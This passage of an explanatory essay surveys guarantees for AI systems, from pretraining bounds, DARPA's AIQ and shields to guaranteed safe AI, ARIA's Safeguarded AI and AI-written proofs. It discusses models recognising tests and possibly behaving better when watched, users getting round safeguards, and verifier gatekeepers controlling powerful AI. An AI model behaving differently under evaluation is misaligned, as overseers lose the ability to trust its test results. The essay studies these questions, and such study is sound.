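Bounds also exist for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied Pythia, a family of open models whose training data are public. In their worked example, a typical model has a training loss of about 2, and the bound for new text is about 1.8 higher. A loss of 2 means giving the correct next token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 3.8 means about 2%. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens would give 0.002%, so the bound still guarantees predictions far better than chance. Finzi and colleagues use it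 mainly to explain why larger models generalise better. The bound covers only a rounded version of the model and its average prediction of single tokens in contexts from the training data, so a model could satisfy it and still give false or harmful answers.

### What AIQ teams have published

The public results of DARPA's AIQ programme are so far few and mostly theoretical. Two 2025 papers from a group that includes Harvard researchers acknowledge the same AIQ grant. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* studies models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, and relates their performance to how closely the test tasks match the training tasks. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* studies how a network's depth and width, the length of the prompt and the training time affect this kind of learning. Regression means predicting a number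 from examples, a task that is simple enough to analyse exactly but very different from answering an intelligence analyst's questions.

Another goal of AIQ is to determine when an ability will appear. DARPA's solicitation attributes the apparently sudden appearance of some abilities to poor scoring. For example, if an answer counts only when all ten of its tokens are right, an increase in accuracy per token from 80% to 95% raises the score from 11% to 60%, which makes steady progress look sudden.

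The most concrete public forecast of this kind is in *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), which doesn't appear to be AIQ work. It concerns abilities, such as copying earlier text exactly, that become visible only after a measurable change inside the network. The study fitted one constant to five Pythia models, then predicted when the ability would appear in six others. All six predictions fell within the 25% margin set in advance, with a median error of 5%. A version that needs only one measurement, taken 0.36% of the way through training, also got all six within the margin, with a median error of 12.8%.

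Six successes out of six are encouraging, but even if the models were a random sample, the Clopper–Pearson method would only support a success rate above 61%. The six models were also close relatives of the models used for fitting, since five were Pythia versions trained on deduplicated data. The result does not show that anyone can predict when a much larger model will learn to plan a cyberattack.

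Kitware, a software company, is building MAGNET, the toolkit AIQ will use to test its theories, under a $3.7 million contract described in Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). A paper also titled *MAGNET* introduces the toolkit. A researcher writes a theoretical claim and its assumptions on an "evaluation card", and MAGNET runs the experiments that could confirm or refute the claim. Kitware also plans to generate difficult problems unlike those in the original data.

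Testing a proven claim with MAGNET mainly checks the claim's assumptions. If a theorem guarantees accuracy above 80% under certain conditions and MAGNET measures 70%, the conditions probably did not hold for that model. DARPA's programme manager, Patrick Shafto, has presented work that uses AI to translate AIQ's theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Such checking would rule out errors in the reasoning, but only experiments can show whether the assumptions hold for Llama.

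The paper, from late 2025, describes MAGNET as a prototype. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) reports no measured results from MAGNET. It describes a July 2026 workshop in Seoul with more than 100 papers, and several of the workshop's organisers take part in AIQ. There appear to be no public figures on how often AIQ's predictions held on new tasks, or on whether any theory met DARPA's 5% target, although the first phase was due to end that month.

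A team from the University of Maryland and New York University has a separate $1.8 million award from DARPA to develop guarantees about language models. The University of Maryland's announcement, *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*, doesn't name the programme or report any results. The team plans to use smoothing to keep answers stable when someone rewords a prompt, and to study attacks that unfold over a conversation.

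### Prompts from a different source

Every guarantee in this section depends on the sample resembling real use. The deferral study measured what can happen when it doesn't. It set confidence thresholds on ARC and applied them to TruthfulQA, where at most 20% of the answers given were supposed to be wrong:

| Model | Questions answered | Wrong answers among these |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% |
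| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% |

All five models exceeded the limit, two of them by about 30 percentage points. Gemma3-4B declined most of the questions and was still wrong on half of those it answered. Adjusting the confidence values for each dataset lowered Gemma3-12B's error rate to 20.9%, but the model then answered only about a third of the questions. The same adjustment made almost no difference to Llama3.1-8B.

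A bound can allow for a limited shift between the test prompts and those in real use. If no prompt is more than ten times as likely in real use as in the test, the share of failing prompts can grow at most tenfold, so a tested bound of 0.1% becomes 1%. Someone must justify the factor of ten, and every prompt that users might send must have some chance of appearing in the test. The move from ARC to TruthfulQA breaks the second condition because the questions are different.

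Attackers also break this assumption, because they can send the same failing prompt repeatedly. Evaluators can include known attacks in the sample, as the guardrail study does, but the guarantee then covers only attacks like those. Zhu and colleagues show that if labelled examples from the new source are available and were not used in training, the penalty for the model's complexity disappears from their bound, leaving an ordinary test on the new data.

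### Averages and rare disasters

A model with a failure rate of at most 0.1% could still fail up to 10,000 times a day in a service that answers 10 million prompts a day. The rate could also be much higher for particular kinds of prompts. If 1% of prompts are about drug overdoses, the model could give dangerous advice in response to one in ten of them and still have an overall failure rate of 0.1%.

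The usual remedy is to bound the failure rate in the worst group. The evaluator divides the prompts into groups in advance and tests each separately, with a correction for the number of groups. If 3,000 failure-free trials cover 20 groups equally, each group has 150 trials, and the bound that holds for all groups at once is about 4%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 120,000 failure-free trials in total. Evaluators can also count catastrophic failures separately from minor ones, but the worst failures are usually the rarest, so a useful bound on them takes the most trials to prove.

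An evaluator testing an agent should treat a whole task as one trial, because the risk of failure accumulates over many actions. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, a task of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one failure. Running 3,000 of these trials is much slower and more expensive than testing 3,000 short answers.

### Updates and recognised tests

A new model version needs a new sample. Lamb and colleagues state that their certificates stop applying if anyone changes the monitored model, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the way it selects tokens or the mix of prompts. A small update may barely change the failure rate, but the old sample can't confirm that.

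Even with the same model and prompts, a test may differ from real use if the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than its other recent models did. A model can voice suspicion without behaving differently, but if it behaves better under test, the sample is unrepresentative and more trials can't correct that.

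A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and otherwise fails at its usual rate. If it recognises a share s of the trials, only (1 − s)n of them provide evidence, and the bound after a clean run becomes

3/((1 − s)n).

If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 trials as tests, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. Evaluators don't know what share the model recognises, because it can suspect a test without mentioning it. They can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying prompts from real users, but would still have to show that the model can't tell the tests from real use.

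Counting failures during real use avoids this problem and also captures changes in what users ask. But the ordinary bound isn't valid if someone recalculates it every week and acts on the best-looking result, because each check adds another chance of error. Sequential methods correct for this. One simple version allows a 2.5% chance of error at the first check, half of that at the second, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. After ten weekly checks and 30,000 conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.03%, compared with 0.01% for a single check planned in advance.

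The count must restart whenever the model changes, and it excludes any failure that nobody notices. This kind of monitoring also gives no warning of a rare disaster until after one has happened.

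## Proving the system around the network

Engineers can try to build a system in which a neural network's failure does no harm. They then prove properties of the parts around the network, such as control software, rules and equations of motion. These parts are usually far simpler than the network, and many have a clear specification. The value of such a proof depends on its assumptions about the network and the world.

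### Contracts between parts

In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part of a system has a contract under which it guarantees a property if certain assumptions about the other parts and the surroundings hold. Engineers prove each contract separately, then check that the assumptions each part makes about the others follow from those parts' guarantees.

Suppose a car approaches a distant, stationary obstacle at up to 20 metres per second. Ten times a second, a network estimates the distance from a camera image, and a controller brakes fully once the estimate is 32 metres or less. The contracts could be:

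- Network: the estimate is within 3 metres of the true distance.
- Controller: if the network keeps its contract, braking starts with more than 27 metres left. At the last check before braking, the estimate was above 32 metres, so the true distance was above 29, and the car covers at most 2 metres between checks.
- Brakes: on a dry road, the car stops within 25 metres.

Together, the contracts imply that the car stops more than 2 metres short of the obstacle. Proving the controller's contract takes only arithmetic, and engineers can test the brakes. The network's contract is the hardest to prove, but the calculation shows how accurate the network has to be. With 2 metres to spare, an error of up to 5 metres would still be safe. The network also doesn't have to recognise what the obstacle is.

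*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that many learned parts have no specification from which to write a contract, and recommends earlier work by Sanjit Seshia and others on inferring contracts automatically. The 5-metre limit is a contract of this kind, since it follows from the requirement that the car not hit anything. The specification gap remains, because the limit has to hold for every image the camera might record.

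Contracts can depend on each other in a circle. For example, the network may be accurate only if the camera tilts less than 2 degrees. That tilt depends on how the controller brakes, and the controller in turn relies on the network. The argument is still valid if each guarantee relies only on what the other parts did earlier, because the proof can then proceed one moment at a time.

A contract may also hold only with a certain probability. If the network breaks its contract on at most 10 trips in 100,000 and the brakes on at most 1, then at most 11 trips in 100,000 can end in a collision, whether or not the failures are related. Multiplying failure rates is riskier because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, two redundant components that each fail at a rate of at most 1/n fail together at a rate of at most 1/n² only if their failures are independent. Two cameras that each miss 1% of obstacles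 would both miss the same obstacle 0.01% of the time if their misses were independent, but 1% of the time if fog caused all the misses and blinded both cameras at once.

### Shields

A shield is a checked set of rules that examines each action a network proposes and replaces it if it could lead to an unsafe state. For example, a warehouse robot drives along a row of floor tiles towards a staircase. In each step, a network raises the speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or keeps it, up to a maximum of 3, and the robot then moves that number of tiles. A robot that moves at speed v and then slows down as fast as it can covers

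v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 tiles.

The shield allows speed 1 only if at least 1 tile remains, speed 2 only if at least 3 remain, and speed 3 only if at least 6 remain. If the robot is moving at speed 2 with 5 tiles remaining and the network outputs speed 3, the shield keeps the robot at speed 2.

After any move that the shield allows, enough tiles remain for the robot to slow down by 1 in the next step. The shield therefore always has a safe action to choose, and a robot that starts at rest never reaches the stairs. This proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it holds whether the network has 300 neurons or 300 billion.

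Run-time assurance, as in the Collins taxiing demonstration, hands control to a different controller after an alarm, while a shield corrects individual actions. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, which falls between the two. It lets an advanced controller do anything from which a simpler baseline controller could still bring the system back to safety, so the verifier only has to check a few steps ahead.

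The robot's shield relies on a correct count of the remaining tiles and on a floor dry enough for the robot to slow down as expected. If a neural network counts the tiles from camera images and can be off by one, the shield has to subtract one from the count to be safe. A shield also enforces only the rules it has, and this one has no rule against blocking a fire exit, so it would let the robot do that.

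Some rules, like the one about school buses, also depend on facts that only a learned component can supply. DARPA's neuro-symbolic programmes try to combine rules and networks more closely than a shield does.

### Logic inside the learned system

VNN-COMP 2026, which ANSR partly supported, tests verifiers on networks alone, so its results don't show whether a system that combines networks with rules is any safer.

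CLARA's technical plan is more specific. Grosof wants to base it on logic programs, which are sets of if-then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. One existing system that combines such rules with networks is DeepProbLog, which trains both together. Suppose its task is to add two handwritten digits. The network gives the first image a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being an 8, and the second an 80% chance of being a 5 and a 20% chance of being a 6. The rule for addition turns these into probabilities for the sum:

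- 8 (3 + 5): 72%
- 9 (3 + 6): 18%
- 13 (8 + 5): 8%
- 14 (8 + 6): 2%

If the correct sum is 9, training adjusts the network to assign a higher probability to the second image being a 6, even though nobody has labelled the individual digits. The system doesn't have to learn addition from examples and can't add incorrectly. However, the 72% is only as reliable as the network's probabilities.

Reasoning with many uncertain facts quickly becomes too slow. Grosof gives the example of 600 true-or-false statements. Giving the probability of every combination takes 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, more than 10¹⁸⁰. If the statements form 60 independent groups of ten, only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440, are needed. CLARA's approach assumes that real problems have enough structure of this kind for computing time to grow only polynomially. If the groups were not actually independent, for example because fog affected several at once,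 the computed probabilities would be wrong, as with the two cameras, even if every step of the reasoning were correct.

Grosof also proposes "restraint", which lets the system label some questions "undefined" instead of working them out. This saves time, but a targeting system would have to treat "undefined" as a reason not to fire.

CLARA proves one answer at a time, so its polynomial-time target doesn't require solving the NP-hard problem of verifying a network for all inputs. Its rules also influence what the network learns, which is an advantage over a shield. But the proof for the warehouse robot would still hold if the network were completely replaced, whereas a combined system would need at least some retraining.

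### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of protection to powerful AI systems that act in the open world. Their 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. The argument for "guaranteed safe AI" has five premises:

1. Testing alone can't give high confidence in a powerful system. Testers may miss a failure that an attacker later finds, and a system may behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.
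2. Safety concerns what happens in the world as a result of an output. A proof therefore needs a world model, a mathematical description that predicts the consequences of each action and includes its own uncertainty.
3. A safety specification has to state, in terms of the world model, which consequences are acceptable. Ideally, society would decide on the acceptable level of risk collectively.
4. A verifier has to prove that the AI system, or a particular output, meets the specification in the model, or at least bound the probability that it doesn't.
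5. The AI system itself can remain a black box. If the verifier checks each proposed action before it takes effect, nobody has to understand how the network chose it.

The warehouse shield is a miniature version. Its world model is the rule that speed v moves the robot v tiles, its specification is that the robot never reaches the stairs, and its verifier compares two numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues rank much more ambitious versions of each component by how much safety they would provide:

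| Component | Weak version | Stronger version | Most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Assumptions hidden in the training data | Causal model that human experts have fully audited | Model proved to follow from the laws of physics |
| Specification | Intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Everything people might want in every situation |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure | Proof that people can read and check |

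(For the world model they add one further level, at which no model is necessary because the specification holds in every possible world.)

Their examples differ greatly in difficulty. One is translating a program from C to Rust, a safer language. The specification is that both programs behave alike and that the new one lacks certain security flaws, and the world model only has to describe the allowed inputs and the attacker's abilities. Another is a system that diagnoses diseases, whose world model would have to describe the human body.

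### Can anyone model the world closely enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof did not guarantee a safe landing or rule out a defective transistor. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

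Dickson argues that the most important threats are too complex to model. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects a person would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, simulating one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes was close to the limit of what was possible. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares such demands to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The effects of a chatbot's answer are even harder to model, because the user might post it online or quote it in a speech.

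A model also needs data on the initial state of the world. Google researchers who mapped a millionth of a human brain collected 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replies that a useful model can be a sound over-approximation rather than an exact description, like the reachable sets for vehicles. For example, a model may specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a proof that relies on this limit is valid for any temperature below it. Similarly, the model needs limits on the starting conditions, not complete measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, by allowing a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them.

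This answers the objection in principle, but the caution it requires limits how the system can operate. The car in the braking example takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second. If the model allows for pedestrians running in any direction at 3 metres per second, the car must stay at least about 7.5 metres from everyone at that speed. If the car slows to 5 metres per second, the distance falls to about 2 metres. Such limits could work in a fenced warehouse, but probably not on a city street. Human drivers manage because they have learned from experience, without proof, to expect most pedestrians to stay on the pavement.

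Proponents also reject the choice between a perfect proof and a mere estimate, because a verifier can prove an upper limit on a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A plan of 1,000 steps has a guaranteed probability of only 37% if ε is 0.1%, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million. Establishing ε requires comparing the model with data. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 3 million independent steps without an error to show that ε is below one in a million. A robot that takes 20 steps per second would need at least 42 hours, and in practice much longer, because consecutive steps are not independent. This is feasible in a warehouse, but the proof then includes a statistical guarantee, which holds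 only if the future resembles the sample.

Dickson expects guarantees to hold only for short periods. Ammann considers such guarantees useful too, since operators can shut a system down or switch it to a safe mode unless a verifier approves it for another period. This suits machines that can stop safely, but it doesn't help with actions whose harm appears after the period ends, such as publishing instructions for a weapon.

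Another option is to prove something narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain known pathogens, which requires checking against a list rather than simulating a body. That goal is realistic, but it doesn't cover unlisted pathogens, which are the ones that worry Dickson.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system that could carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need to predict the world reliably. But such a system only needs to predict the effects of one plan that works, while a verifier needs a model that holds for every plan it approves. They argue more convincingly that all safety methods rely on assumptions, and that using a world model at least means writing them down.

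The last objection is that a proof may not describe the machine in use. A buyer can't easily tell whether a DNA synthesiser has the same circuits as the one in the proof, and someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect it at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections. The 2024 proposal relies on hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. This may protect a device from its owner, but it doesn't show that the manufacturer built it as described. Ammann's 2026 plan for Britain's research programme still lists this as an open problem.

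### Safeguarded AI changes course

That programme is Safeguarded AI, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple was its first director. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

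The programme has since dropped much of this. In November 2025 it cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI to use its tools, and it later moved that part's £18 million to the tools themselves. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. The programme then cancelled the planned second phase of physical applications. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was that companies had released high-risk AI openly, contrary to one of the programme's original hypotheses. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

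Ammann is now the director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and focuses on open-source tools for AI-assisted proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application. Under its current funding call, described in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate partner attacks the systems they have verified. A few earlier projects on physical systems continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains.

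The programme changed because of the pace of AI and politics, not because an experiment failed, so none of this shows that a gatekeeper can't work. But the programme no longer plans the demonstrations that would have tested the idea most directly, with advanced AI controlling physical systems under a proved guarantee.

Better evidence supports the new focus. In HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The main weakness of HACMS was how much human work the proofs required.

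### Proofs written by AI

The seL4 operating-system kernel, one of the verified components in HACMS, shows how much work the proofs took. Donaldson (2026) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code. After its developers added one feature, updating the proofs took about a person-year.

AI has greatly reduced this cost. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof Code had verified core parts of the code behind the Signal protocol in four weeks. The protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the work included these steps:

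1. Researchers and AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. One goal is that messages sent before and after an attacker briefly gains access to a device remain protected.
2. AI agents described in Lean how the processor's instructions and a Linux program behave.
3. The agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million lines to show that the compiled program follows it.
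4. The agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to check.

The proof covers the compiled program, so it also rules out errors introduced by the compiler. The team tested the method by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system proved that the altered version was insecure.

People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. That is 0.4% of the total, and short enough for experts to read. The proof treats the basic cryptographic functions as contracts, so it is a very large example of assume-guarantee reasoning. The proof applies to one code library compiled for one type of processor. It does not cover the whole app or protect someone whose phone an attacker still controls.

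The team also had a head start from earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that Google has not disclosed the cost, so the saving in human work can't yet be compared with the spending on computing.

Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, also reports that a proof about the programming language Move took 27 working days with AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company uses AI agents to verify parts of its own cryptographic library.

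### Why networks benefit less

Nobody has to trust an AI system that writes proofs, because a small conventional program checks every step. If the AI makes a mistake, the checker rejects the proof, and the mistake wastes only time. But Donaldson warns that the checker can't detect a mistake in the specification.

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI system could prove that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A human reviewer can notice the omission because everyone agrees on what sorting means. DeepMind's Swarat Chaudhuri, quoted in Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, therefore opposes letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, which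 would let it set the standard for judging its own work.

Cryptographic code is especially well suited to verification because Microsoft could start from published standards that define what each algorithm must compute. For most other software, as Metz reports in the New York Times, someone first has to write down how the program should behave, and its designers can't anticipate everything users will do. A network that detects pedestrians or answers medical questions is even harder to specify. An AI system could propose a definition of "harmless", but people would have no agreed standard to check it against.

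Even when a network has a specification, proving that the network meets it may be infeasible. An agent can verify ordinary code piece by piece, as Turing did, but a network's weights can't be divided this way. Donaldson doubts that AI will fundamentally change what automatic verification can handle, because a language model can't reduce the number of cases a system has.

A violation of a network's specification is quick to check, but a proof that none exists may have to be very long. If most complexity theorists are right, there are networks that meet their specifications but for which the shortest proof of this grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. AI may find such a proof sooner than a person would, but the proof would still be at least that long.

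These are worst cases, and AI can still help with networks that have more structure. It can write faster verifiers, as Vibecheck shows. It might also work out how a network solves its task, which would make compact proofs possible for more than toy models. Ammann hopes to train neural certificates, like the safety certificates and Lyapunov functions described earlier. These are hard to find but much easier to check. All of these approaches still require a specification.

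Donaldson's own project, Keystone, which ARIA funds, avoids the problem by verifying the software that runs language models. This software has an unusually clear specification, because the weights and the preceding tokens define exactly what a transformer should compute for the next token. The aim is to prove that fast, complicated serving programs compute this function. Related proofs could show that one customer's prompts never leak to another customer using the same GPU. A verified server would run the model exactly as its developers trained it, so it would still produce any dangerous answers the model gives.
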